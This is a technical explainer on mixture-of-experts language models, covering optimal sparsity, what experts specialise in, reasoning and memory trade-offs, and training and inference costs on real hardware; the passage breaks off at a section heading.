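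Both results could hold if the best ratio depends on compute relative to size. Ludziejewski and colleagues' table suggests that it does, since the best number of experts falls as compute rises at a given memory limit. Abnar and colleagues report in one passage that the best sparsity falls with more compute, but in their summary they report that it rises.

The constant 20% may also reflect how Li and colleagues built their models. At each size, they used the same width and depth for every activation ratio, and attention always held about 6% of the total parameters. By their published dimensions, attention took about 40% of the FLOPs in the 7-billion-parameter model at a 20% ratio, but 77% at a 9% ratio, well above the 20 to 50% that Ant Group found workable. The sparsest models may therefore have done badly because they had too little compute left for their experts. These models also used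 only one routed expert per token, which generally did worse in Li and colleagues' own tests. A design with smaller attention layers might have a lower optimal activation ratio. Li and colleagues trained nothing larger than 7 billion parameters and accept that the best ratio might shift somewhat in much bigger models.

### Why the largest models activate only 3 to 5%

The 20% optimum applies when total parameters are fixed. Developers of the largest models usually start from a compute budget and let the total grow, which changes the optimum.

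DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. A model with the same number of active parameters but an activation ratio of 20% would have 245 billion in total. Training either model on 33 trillion tokens would take about the same compute, and the compute-only scaling laws predict a lower loss for the larger one. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead activated 20% of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 320 billion, the same compute would cover only about 5 trillion tokens.

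A formula in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* captures both situations. It comes from models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters:

loss ∝ (total parameters)^−0.052 × (number of experts)^0.023 × (experts selected)^−0.018

If total parameters are fixed, doubling the number of experts without selecting more per token raises the loss by 1.6%, because the layers have to become narrower or fewer to make room. If the model can grow instead, its parameter count nearly doubles and the loss falls by about 2%. The paper recommends using as much of the available memory as possible, then selecting as many experts per token as the inference budget allows, without making the total number of experts larger than necessary.

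The formula probably overstates the penalty for sparsity at a fixed size, because every model in the fit trained on the same number of tokens. The sparser models needed less computation per token, but they weren't trained on extra text to make use of the savings. The study also included no dense models, so its results can't show whether a sparse model beats a dense one at equal memory.

Practical limits eventually stop the total parameter count from growing. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, an Amazon study, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. When only FLOPs were limited, the best choice was the sparsest model in the fitted range, with an activation ratio of 1.5%. With a budget of four servers for five days, the best choice was a less sparse model, whose predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's.

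## What do experts learn, and which abilities gain most?

The last two sections compared models mainly by loss, but two models with the same loss can be good at different things. Studies of routing show how experts divide up text, and tests of individual abilities show where the extra parameters help.

### Subjects, syntax and single words

Jiang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that each Mixtral expert received from different parts of the Pile and found no obvious subject specialists. The only slight exception was a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. Patterns appeared in wording and formatting instead. The word "self" in Python code, "Question" in English and the spaces that indent code each often went to the same expert. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In a middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28% of the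 time, compared with 12.5% by chance. In the first layer, the figure was only 14 to 15%.

*OLMoE* introduced two similar measures:

domain specialisation = tokens of a domain sent to an expert / all tokens of that domain

vocabulary specialisation = occurrences of a token sent to an expert / all its occurrences

OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts for each token, so an expert with no specialization would be selected 12.5% of the time for any kind of text or any particular token. Its experts were instead selected more often for certain kinds of text and certain tokens. This specialization formed early. After 40% of training, up to about 80% of the router's selections already matched those of the finished model.

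Almost the same measurement therefore produced different results for Mixtral and OLMoE. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) suggests that Mixtral began as a converted dense model, which would have left its experts similar to one another. Expert size may also matter. Each Mixtral expert handles about a quarter of all tokens, which makes narrow specialization difficult.

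Besides the context-independent routing described earlier, *OpenMoE* found little specialisation by programming language but a clearer division between natural languages. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute OpenMoE's context-independent routing to insufficient training. How much token identity affects routing also depends on the layer. They put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and gave both to gpt-oss-20b. The first layer routed the word to largely the same experts in both texts, but later layers routed it to increasingly different ones.

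### A standing committee?

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found little specialisation in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and averaged each expert's router weight over the questions in each domain. They then took the k experts with the highest averages in each domain, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token.

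They compared pairs of domains using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight with seven in common score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, so the domains had nearly the same top experts.

They call the stable core a "standing committee". In the layers they examined most closely, it had two to five experts and received 30 to 70% of the router weight. The router repeatedly sent words such as "the" and "Which" to these experts, while it spread technical terms over many others. Switching off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3 and 12%, depending on the layer. They did not systematically compare this with switching off other heavily used experts, which might do as much damage.

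The choice of tokens probably explains part of the overlap. By default, the method reads the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, so the last token may be identical in all nine domains.

The study's Gini coefficients, which measure how concentrated the weight is among experts, fit this explanation. The coefficient is 0 when all experts have equal weight, and 1 − m/E when m of E experts share all the weight equally. It was 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3, equivalent to about seven, five and seven experts sharing the weight equally. These models select eight, six and eight experts per token, so the average over all the questions was about as concentrated as the routing of one token. Load balancing should prevent such concentration over all the tokens of ordinary text. But Wang, Xu and colleagues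 also report supplementary results on web text, so a shared ending may not be the whole explanation.

### Why the measures disagree

A router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models and argue that specialisation simply reflects how a model arranges its vectors. Texts on different subjects have different vectors on average, so researchers who compare whole datasets find specialised experts.

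The pattern is much harder to see in individual problems. The same team took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same model.

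Expert selection also depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or answering it. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The selections diverged once the model began to answer the question, so measuring only prompts would have missed the difference.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for specialisation in something narrower than a subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a token's vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into 10.8 groups on average in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. Random features would fall into 16.6 groups on average, and the features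 of an expert devoted to one subject would all fall into one.

A typical expert thus seems to have many narrow specialities, only loosely related. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. They add that balancing within small batches may have the same effect, because it discourages specialisation by subject. This account is compatible with the narrow roles that Herbst and colleagues described, such as closing brackets, if one expert can have several roles.

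Texts from different domains can also use different parts of the same expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the most important 6.25% of the experts' inner units for different texts. The selections overlapped by 68 to 81% within a domain but by only 19 to 37% across domains, a larger difference than routing alone could produce. Counting the tokens sent to each expert can't reveal this specialisation.

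### A theoretical limit on reasoning

If experts store different things, adding more of them should help most with tasks that depend on memory. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument mathematically for one-layer Transformers.

Their reasoning problem is a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. The model has to decide whether a path of exactly two links connects a given start and end, which means finding a point linked to both. Attention first condenses the list of links into one vector, and the experts see only that vector. If it is too short to hold the necessary information about every point, no expert can recover what is missing. For a graph with V points and an input of N tokens, a model can solve the problem only if

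width × number of attention heads ≥ constant × V / log N

The number of experts does not appear in this condition. A dense model with one attention head and a width of V can solve the problem. If total parameters are fixed, a model with K experts must be √K times narrower, so 64 experts of width 128 take about as many parameters as a dense model of width 1,024. With enough experts, the sparse model becomes too narrow to solve a problem that the dense one can solve.

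However, this limit comes from the narrow width, and a dense model with a width of 128 would have it too. The proof shows that experts cannot replace width, but not that adding experts to a model of a given width makes it reason worse. It also covers only a single layer that outputs its answer directly, whereas real models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps.

For memory, the task is to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random sequences. A dense model needs roughly n parameters and uses all of them on every input. In a sparse model of width m, each of K experts has to remember only about n/K sequences, and the router needs m numbers per expert. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

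active parameters ≈ n/K + K × m

The model uses the fewest parameters per input when the number of experts is K = √(n/m), where n is the number of sequences and m is the width. With a million sequences and a width of 100, the best number of experts is 100, and the model uses about 20,000 parameters per input instead of a million, though it still has to store about a million.

### Phone books, graphs and benchmarks

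Jelassi and colleagues then trained small models on both kinds of task. In the memory test, models learned invented phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries. Each model's score was the largest book it could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Sparse models did as well as dense ones with the same total parameters, even when they used only two of 64 experts. One with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

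In the reasoning test, models had to find the shortest path between two points in new 50-point graphs. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

The group also trained language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of general or mathematical text. Sparse models again roughly matched dense ones with the same total parameters on factual questions, but did worse on common-sense and mathematics tests. Sparse models above 159 million parameters also had a larger gap between their accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests they relied more on memorised solutions.

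This comparison gives the dense models an advantage in training compute. All the models trained on similar amounts of text, so a dense model used far more compute than a sparse one with the same total parameters. The reasoning results show that inactive parameters are a poor substitute for computation, but they don't show that a sparse model reasons worse than a dense one trained with the same compute.

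### The best sparsity for reasoning

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) compared sparse models that differed in width, number of experts (8 to 256) and number of experts selected per token (2 to 16). They trained every model on 125 billion tokens.

When width and the number of experts selected per token were fixed, adding experts always lowered the training loss. Results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, improved as the loss fell. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the loss on the correct answers fell at first but then rose while the training loss kept falling, and accuracy could fall too. Models with few active parameters still gained from greater sparsity, but those with more active parameters did better at mathematics when they were less sparse. Models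 trained mostly on Python code showed the same pattern on programming tests.

Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that in models with many more parameters, each expert sees too little text. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more experts for each token were better at reasoning.

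Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems and taking the most common answer from 128 attempts both raised scores, but models with too many experts still lagged behind.

The peak depends on the amount of training text, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more text could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per total parameter. This is close to their optimum, although nobody has shown that that optimum applies to models that large.

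The two mid-sized K2-Horizon models performed almost equally, and the sparse one was trained on about 600 tokens per parameter. This also suggests that training on a lot of text reduces any penalty from sparsity.

The line between memory and reasoning is also less clear than these results suggest. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a memory task, while Jelassi and colleagues group it with common-sense reasoning.

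### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro

DeepSeek tested V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro with no written reasoning, with high effort and with maximum effort.

| Test | Flash, none | Flash, high | Flash, max | Pro, none | Pro, high | Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA (facts) | 71.5 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 84.4 |
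| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 1.0 | 19.1 | 33.0 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 49.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

At maximum reasoning effort, Flash beat Pro at high effort on both mathematics tests and on LiveCodeBench. On SimpleQA-Verified, Pro without written reasoning still scored 11 points higher than Flash at maximum effort. DeepSeek attributes this knowledge gap to Flash's smaller size. A model can work out an answer over many steps, but it can't derive an obscure fact that it never stored. Flash also trailed Pro on Terminal-Bench, so its weakness is not limited to factual recall.

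The comparison is only suggestive, because Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as Flash and also uses 3.8 times as many per token. Total parameters alone don't determine knowledge, either. In DeepSeek's tests, Flash scored higher than the older and larger V3.2 on 11 of the 12 knowledge tests.

### What equal loss implies

Two models can have the same loss but different abilities, because loss is an average over tokens. Suppose 5% of tokens depend on recalling a fact and another 5% on a step of reasoning. If one model's loss is 0.2 lower than another's on the factual tokens, 0.2 higher on the reasoning tokens and the same on the rest, their average losses are equal.

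When Jelassi and colleagues compared models with equal perplexity, the sparse ones were better at factual questions and about as good at reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning could differ between models with equal training loss, and that those selecting more experts per token did better. The amount of training text per parameter may explain why only Nakamura and colleagues found that sparsity hurt reasoning at equal loss. Jelassi and colleagues trained even their largest models on about 30 tokens per parameter, so none of their models fell below the level at which Nakamura and colleagues saw reasoning decline.

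Such differences are not unique to sparse models, and they vary across reasoning tests. Nakamura and colleagues produced similar gaps between loss and reasoning performance by changing only the learning rate or the initial weights. In Ant Group's comparison at nearly equal loss, the sparse model scored slightly higher in mathematics but much lower on BIG-Bench Hard.

A compute saving at equal loss means that the sparse model needs less training compute than a dense model to predict text like that used to measure the loss equally well. The saving may be larger for factual recall. It could be smaller for reasoning, especially if the model has many experts, selects few of them and trains on little text for its size. Developers therefore need to measure reasoning separately.

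## How much of the saving survives on real hardware?

Developers pay for chips by the hour, so a saving in FLOPs lowers their costs only if the chips finish sooner. The speedup has often been smaller than the saving in FLOPs. For example, Switch-C's fourteenfold saving over T5-XXL produced only a fourfold speedup. Sparse models spend time moving tokens between chips during training, and when generating text they may also have to read many more weights from memory than an equally good dense model.

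### Two exchanges in every layer

Under expert parallelism, each chip holds a few of a layer's experts and processes its own share of the text. After routing, every chip may have tokens for every other chip, so they all exchange data at once in an all-to-all exchange called the dispatch. A second all-to-all exchange, the combine, then returns the experts' outputs to the chips the tokens came from. In training, the backward pass repeats both exchanges in the opposite direction, making four per layer.

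In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the vector sent to an expert for each token takes up 7,168 bytes, at 8 bits per number, and the output sent back takes up 14,336 bytes, at 16 bits. With six routed experts in each of 61 layers, a forward pass moves up to 7.9 megabytes per token. NVIDIA says communication may account for more than half of DeepSeek-V3's training time if developers don't optimise it.

DeepSeek hides communication time by computing while data is being sent. Its software for V4 splits each layer's experts into small groups, or waves. While a chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. In DeepSeek's measurements, communication within a layer took less time than computation, so nearly all the communication time can be hidden. The method ran general inference workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software without it, and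 some workloads with small batches up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek reports no speedup figure for training.

Larger experts make it easier for a chip to hide all its communication behind computation. For each token sent to an expert, the chips do 6 × h × d FLOPs and transmit 3 × h bytes, where h is the model's width and d is the expert's inner width. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 FLOPs per byte for V4-Pro. To hide all its communication, a chip that does 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit FLOPs per second would need a connection of about 730 gigabytes per second. The fastest links within a server can provide that, but connections between servers are usually much slower.

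### Waiting for the busiest chip

Hiding communication doesn't help if the other chips have to wait for an overloaded one. Kimi K3's training software avoids such waits by placing copies of busy experts on other chips. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoonEP*, describe how it works, and Open Source For You reports that Moonshot AI released the code alongside K3's weights. For each layer and micro-batch:

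1. The router selects experts, and the software counts the tokens for each.
2. A planning program decides which experts to copy and where.
3. The receiving chips fetch the copies' weights before the expert computation starts.
4. Every chip processes the same number of token copies. With 4,096 tokens per chip and eight experts per token, that is 32,768.
5. In the backward pass, the software adds each copy's gradients to those of the original expert.

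Chen and colleagues compared MoonEP with DeepEP, a library from DeepSeek, on eight NVIDIA H20 chips. As they made the routing more uneven, training steps took longer with DeepEP until a chip ran out of memory, while step time stayed flat with MoonEP. Each chip needs memory for as many borrowed experts as it owns in one layer, but all layers share that memory. In a model with 92 expert layers, like K3, the copies therefore add only about 1% to the memory for expert weights.

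### Training time compared with dense models

DeepSeek's 2024 report on V3 lists 2.79 million GPU hours for training the model on NVIDIA H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. These figures exclude earlier research and test runs. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million of those hours. Meta's model card for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, lists 30.8 million GPU hours on H100 chips.

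By the FLOP rule, Llama 3.1 needed 11.5 times as much computation as V3, and it took about 11 times as many chip-hours, so nearly all of the saving in computation became a saving in chip-hours. But DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, which gives these chips twice the peak speed of the 16-bit format Meta used. Both runs averaged about 340 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, so V3 used a much smaller share of its available speed. Some of that loss may come from the H800's links to other chips, which are slower than the H100's.

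V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. But the two companies used different data and training methods, so the elevenfold gap doesn't measure how much the mixture-of-experts architecture saves.

In OLMoE's more controlled test, the sparse model matched the performance of a dense model with the same number of active parameters using about a third as many tokens, and therefore about a third of the FLOPs. But it processed only 23,600 tokens per second per chip, compared with 37,500 for the dense model, so it reached that performance only about twice as fast.

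Microsoft researchers reported a larger saving in 2022 with DeepSpeed-MoE, a system for training and running mixture-of-experts models. Their sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters matched the quality of a dense model with 6.7 billion and trained about five times as fast on 128 chips. The speedup roughly equalled the ratio between the two models' active parameters.

### Choosing a design for a cluster

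The scaling law in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* favours sparsity and small experts when only FLOPs are limited, but the paper estimates that both increase the time per FLOP. Its performance model predicts that, on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips, the sparsest design would take 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one, and the design with the smallest experts would take 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest.

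For 256 chips and 20 days of training, the best design in the paper's search selects two of 96 experts and activates 14.5 billion parameters, or 4.4% of its total. It would use only 12.4% of the chips' peak speed. A less sparse model with larger experts could do 58% more FLOPs in the same time but would end with a higher loss. Across the cluster sizes and training times in the study, the best designs activated between about 4% and 8.5% of their parameters. The largest open models activate 3 to 5%, near the lower end of that range.

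The Amazon team then trained four models that each select two experts per token. Expert width in the table is relative to a standard feed-forward network. Speed is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that each model used, relative to the fastest of the four.

| Routed experts | Expert width | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Predicted speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
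| 128 | 1/4 | 8.5 | 250 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 5.6 | 126 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 1/4 | 8.5 | 66 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 1/2 | 7.3 | 66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The performance model predicted the order correctly but overestimated how much sparsity slows training. The two models with 8.5 billion active parameters differ only in their number of experts. The one with four times as many trained 8% slower, compared with a predicted 36%. Halving the width of the experts in the 128-expert model slowed training more, by about 18%.

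The choice of measure also affected which model looked better. For most of training, the model with the smallest experts had a lower loss than the 250-billion-parameter model after the same number of FLOPs. When the two were compared by chip time, the larger model overtook it much earlier. They were very close by the end. The study can help in choosing among sparse designs, but it has no dense model, so it doesn't measure how much time they save over a dense one.

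### Why generating text is different

A model processes many prompt tokens at once, much as it does in training. But it writes only one token per request at each step, and the chips must read the weights from memory again each time. A chip that can read 8 terabytes and do 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit FLOPs per second does about 560 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one 8-bit weight. Each weight needs only 2 FLOPs per token, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory unless about 280 tokens share every weight it reads.

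Servers therefore process many requests together in a batch. But each request has its own KV cache, which grows with the length of the text, so memory limits how many requests can share the weights.

### The qs inequality

In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026) argue that experts make this problem worse in two ways. Each expert gets only some of the tokens in a batch, so fewer tokens share its weights. The experts also take up memory that could hold the KV caches of more requests.

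The two AMD researchers use s for the share of routed experts that each token selects, which is 1/32 in DeepSeek-V3. They use q for the size of an equally good dense model, as a multiple of the sparse model's active parameters. If the experts hold W weights in total, a token uses sW of them, and the equally good dense model has qsW weights. In a large batch, nearly every expert receives at least one token, so the chips have to read all W weights. The sparse model therefore reads

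W / (qsW) = 1/(qs)

times as many feed-forward weights as the dense one. If qs is less than 1, the sparse model has the disadvantage. With q = 5, DeepSeek-V3 has a qs of 0.156, so it would read 6.4 times as many weights.

The paper then models how fast V3 and a dense competitor would generate text on 64 chips. For each, it searches for the best way to divide the work and fills the remaining memory with requests.

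| Tokens of context | Requests, V3 | Requests, dense | Dense speed relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1 |
| 16,000 | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3 |
| 128,000 | 244 | 267 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 30 | 33 | 4.2 |
| 4 million | 7 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 16 million | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

At 128,000 tokens, the dense model is 4.5 times as fast, mainly because V3 reads more weights. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest using sparse models mostly for training and then distilling them into dense ones. But distillation can lose much of the benefit, as Fedus and colleagues found with a Switch model.

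All of these speeds come from a cost model, and several of its assumptions favour the dense side. The first is the size of the dense competitor, which the paper calculates as q × s × V3's total parameters, or 105 billion. But V3 also uses its attention layers and shared expert on every token, so it activates 37 billion parameters. A q of 5 therefore implies a dense competitor with 185 billion parameters, and the modelled one is little more than half that size.

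The value of q is itself uncertain. It rests largely on losses from DeepSpeed-MoE, whose sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters reached 2.12 while a dense model of that size reached 2.34. Using Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the AMD researchers calculate

q = (2.34/2.12)^(1/0.076) = 3.7

and get 5.3 for a smaller pair of models. Those sparse models had 128 large experts and used one per token, unlike V3. Ant Group's newer comparison, in which each token used 12 small routed experts, suggests a q of about 7. A higher q makes the dense competitor larger and slower.

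Communication explains the result for short texts. At 1,000 tokens of context, V3's time in the paper's units is 1 for arithmetic, 3 for memory access and 17 for communication that the chips cannot overlap with other work. The dense model's longest step is arithmetic, which takes 10. Arithmetic and memory access overlap, so only the longer of the two counts, and the totals are about 20 for V3 and 10 for the dense model. If V3 could also overlap its communication, as DeepSeek reports for V4, its total would fall to 3 and it would be about three times as fast as the dense model.

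### How batch size changes the result

The ratio 1/(qs) assumes that a batch uses every expert, which isn't true of a small batch. The following derivation, which is the author's own, removes that assumption. If each token selects experts independently and evenly, a given expert goes unused by one token with probability 1 − s and by all B tokens in a batch with probability (1 − s)ᴮ. The chips therefore read a share 1 − (1 − s)ᴮ of the expert weights. Relative to the dense model, the sparse one reads

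(1 − (1 − s)ᴮ) / (qs)

With s = 1/32 and q = 4, this is 0.25 for one token, about 5 for 32 tokens and 8 for a very large batch.

Reading weights also stops limiting speed once enough tokens share them. On the chip described above, the dense model reaches that point at about 280 tokens. The sparse model reaches it at about 9,000, because each expert receives only one token in 32. The last column of the next table uses the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time for each model.

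| Tokens in the batch | Weights read, sparse relative to dense | Time, sparse relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 280 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2,250 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 9,000 | 8.0 | 0.25 |

The sparse model is faster when a batch has fewer than about four tokens or more than about 2,250, and slower in between. At either extreme it is up to four times as fast (q = 4). The qs inequality is therefore right about medium-sized batches but doesn't hold for a single user or a very busy service. This estimate covers only the feed-forward weights, not attention, KV caches or communication. Real tokens also favour some experts over others, so a batch would use somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts.

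### Large batches and smaller caches

Wide expert parallelism is one way to reach the large-batch range. If 64 chips share one copy of the experts, a batch of 2,250 tokens comes to only about 35 requests per chip. Each chip reads only its own few experts and applies them to tokens from the whole cluster. The AMD model covered expert parallelism over at most eight chips. DeepSeek's V3 service, as described in early 2025, used 144 chips, with two routed experts per layer on each.

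That service generated about 14,800 tokens per second on each server of eight H800 chips, with an average context of about 5,000 tokens. A dense model with 185 billion parameters would have to use about 35% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed to match it. That would be high even for a large training run, so V3 probably generated tokens at least as fast as an equally good dense model would have at this context length. The result is only weak evidence about contexts of 128,000 tokens, where far fewer requests fit in memory.

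DeepSpeed-MoE also reached the opposite conclusion from the AMD researchers, although both used the same family of models. It reported that sparse models could generate text up to 4.5 times as fast as dense models of equal quality, for as little as one-ninth of the cost.

A smaller KV cache allows larger batches for long texts. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's. If V3's cache shrank by the same factor, the batch of 244 requests in the AMD model at 128,000 tokens could grow to about 2,400, enough for the sparse model to catch up in the table above. A dense model would gain less from a smaller cache, because a batch of about 280 tokens is already enough to share the work of reading its weights.

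Large clusters only help if their networks are fast enough. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) simulated inference with several network layouts and ways of dividing the model. Communication took an average of 89.4% of the time for Kimi K3 and 95.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though these averages include some very poor configurations. K3's slowest configuration took 3.55 seconds and its fastest took 0.23, so the network layout and the way the model is divided can matter more than the number of FLOPs. DeepSeek found that computation takes longer than communication, but it used carefully tuned software and hardware, and other operators may not get the same result.

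### Four-bit experts

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces both the memory a model needs and the time it takes to read it. This works for dense models too, but sparse models can keep their more sensitive parts at higher precision and still shrink greatly. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the routed experts hold about 98% of the parameters. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists these experts as 4-bit and most other weights as 8-bit. Kimi K3 also uses 4-bit weights, and Moonshot AI trained it at this precision from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards so that it could adapt to the rounding.

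Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, tested how much accuracy a finished model loses when compressed. With 4-bit experts, three models kept 98.4 to 99.4% of their average score on six tests. The researchers also set half of each expert's weights to zero, in a pattern that NVIDIA's newest chips can skip. They chose the zeros and rounded the remaining weights together, trying to keep each expert's output as close as possible to the original.

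| Model | 4-bit experts | 4-bit experts, half the weights zero |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 98.4% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98.8% | 89.3% |

The larger the model, the less accuracy it lost on average from the added zeros, but losses on some tests were bigger than the averages. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's score fell from 85.1 to 78.9 with 4-bit experts alone and to 71.7 with the zeros as well.

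Lee and colleagues also wrote software to run the compressed experts on NVIDIA B200 chips. It ran the expert computation up to 1.65 times as fast as NVIDIA's 4-bit software, but the whole system's throughput was only 1.18 times that of the fastest alternative. Rounding weights to 4 bits thus loses little accuracy, while zeroing half of them loses more and increases speed less.

### Removing experts

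Another way to save memory is expert pruning, which removes whole experts. Most methods use sample texts to choose a fixed set to keep. In *KEEP*, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) show why this stops working when few experts remain. They measured an expert's importance as its router weight multiplied by the size of its output. In three models, the most important quarter of experts accounted for 84 to 94% of the total importance on a single prompt, but a single quarter chosen for all subjects accounted for only 64 to 82%. In one model, the half of the experts most important for mathematics accounted for 93% of the importance on mathematics prompts but 53% on creative writing.

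KEEP therefore makes a new selection for every prompt:

1. The full model reads the prompt, and the software counts how often each expert runs.
2. A small linear formula, fitted beforehand on sample prompts and answers, predicts which experts will matter for the answer.
3. The software keeps the highest-ranked experts in fast memory, and the router can choose only among them while the model writes.

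The prediction is necessary because the model relies on partly different experts to read a prompt and to answer it. The most important quarter of experts for reading overlapped by only 57 to 59% with the most important quarter for answering.

Models with 35 to 749 billion parameters kept at least 99% of their accuracy with half of their experts removed, and 90 to 97% with three quarters removed. On machines whose fast memory could not hold the full model, generation was up to three times as fast as with other software. The machine still has to store every expert, at least on disk, because the full model reads each prompt and the next prompt may need different experts. The method is most useful on a personal machine, because a busy server handles many prompts at once, and together they could need nearly all the experts.

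### Measurements on small devices

A personal computer usually serves one request at a time, which should suit a sparse model. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026), using OLMoE on an Apple laptop and on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer board with 8 gigabytes of memory. All four models had 4-bit weights. The parameter counts are in billions.

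| Model | Active | Total | Laptop, tokens per second | Jetson, tokens per second | Laptop memory (GiB) | Jetson memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 127.4 | 33.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE | 1.3 | 6.9 | 114.5 | 22.9 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 88.0 | 24.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 59.9 | 15.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

On the laptop, OLMoE ran about as fast as its active parameter count would suggest. On the Jetson, it ran 31% slower than Llama-3.2-1B and used 2.1 times as much energy per token. It also filled the board's memory and needed compressed swap space. The router took less than 9% of the time that the Jetson spent on the expert layers, so it was not the cause of the slowdown.

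Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to run a model on such hardware grow with its total parameters, which holds for memory but not for speed. OLMoE stores more than three times as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B but ran 49% faster on the Jetson. The study also compares models by size instead of quality. If q is about 4, the dense model that matches OLMoE would have around 5 billion parameters and probably run much more slowly than any of the three tested.

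Speculative decoding speeds up generation less for sparse models than for dense ones. In this method, a small add-on predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one step. The current version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an add-on that predicts five tokens at a time. A dense model reads its weights once to check all five. With a sparsity of 64, the formula above gives almost five times as many routed experts to read for five tokens as for one. The real number is probably lower, because neighbouring tokens often share experts, as Jiang and colleagues found in Mixtral.

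### Sixty-four chips or two desktop computers

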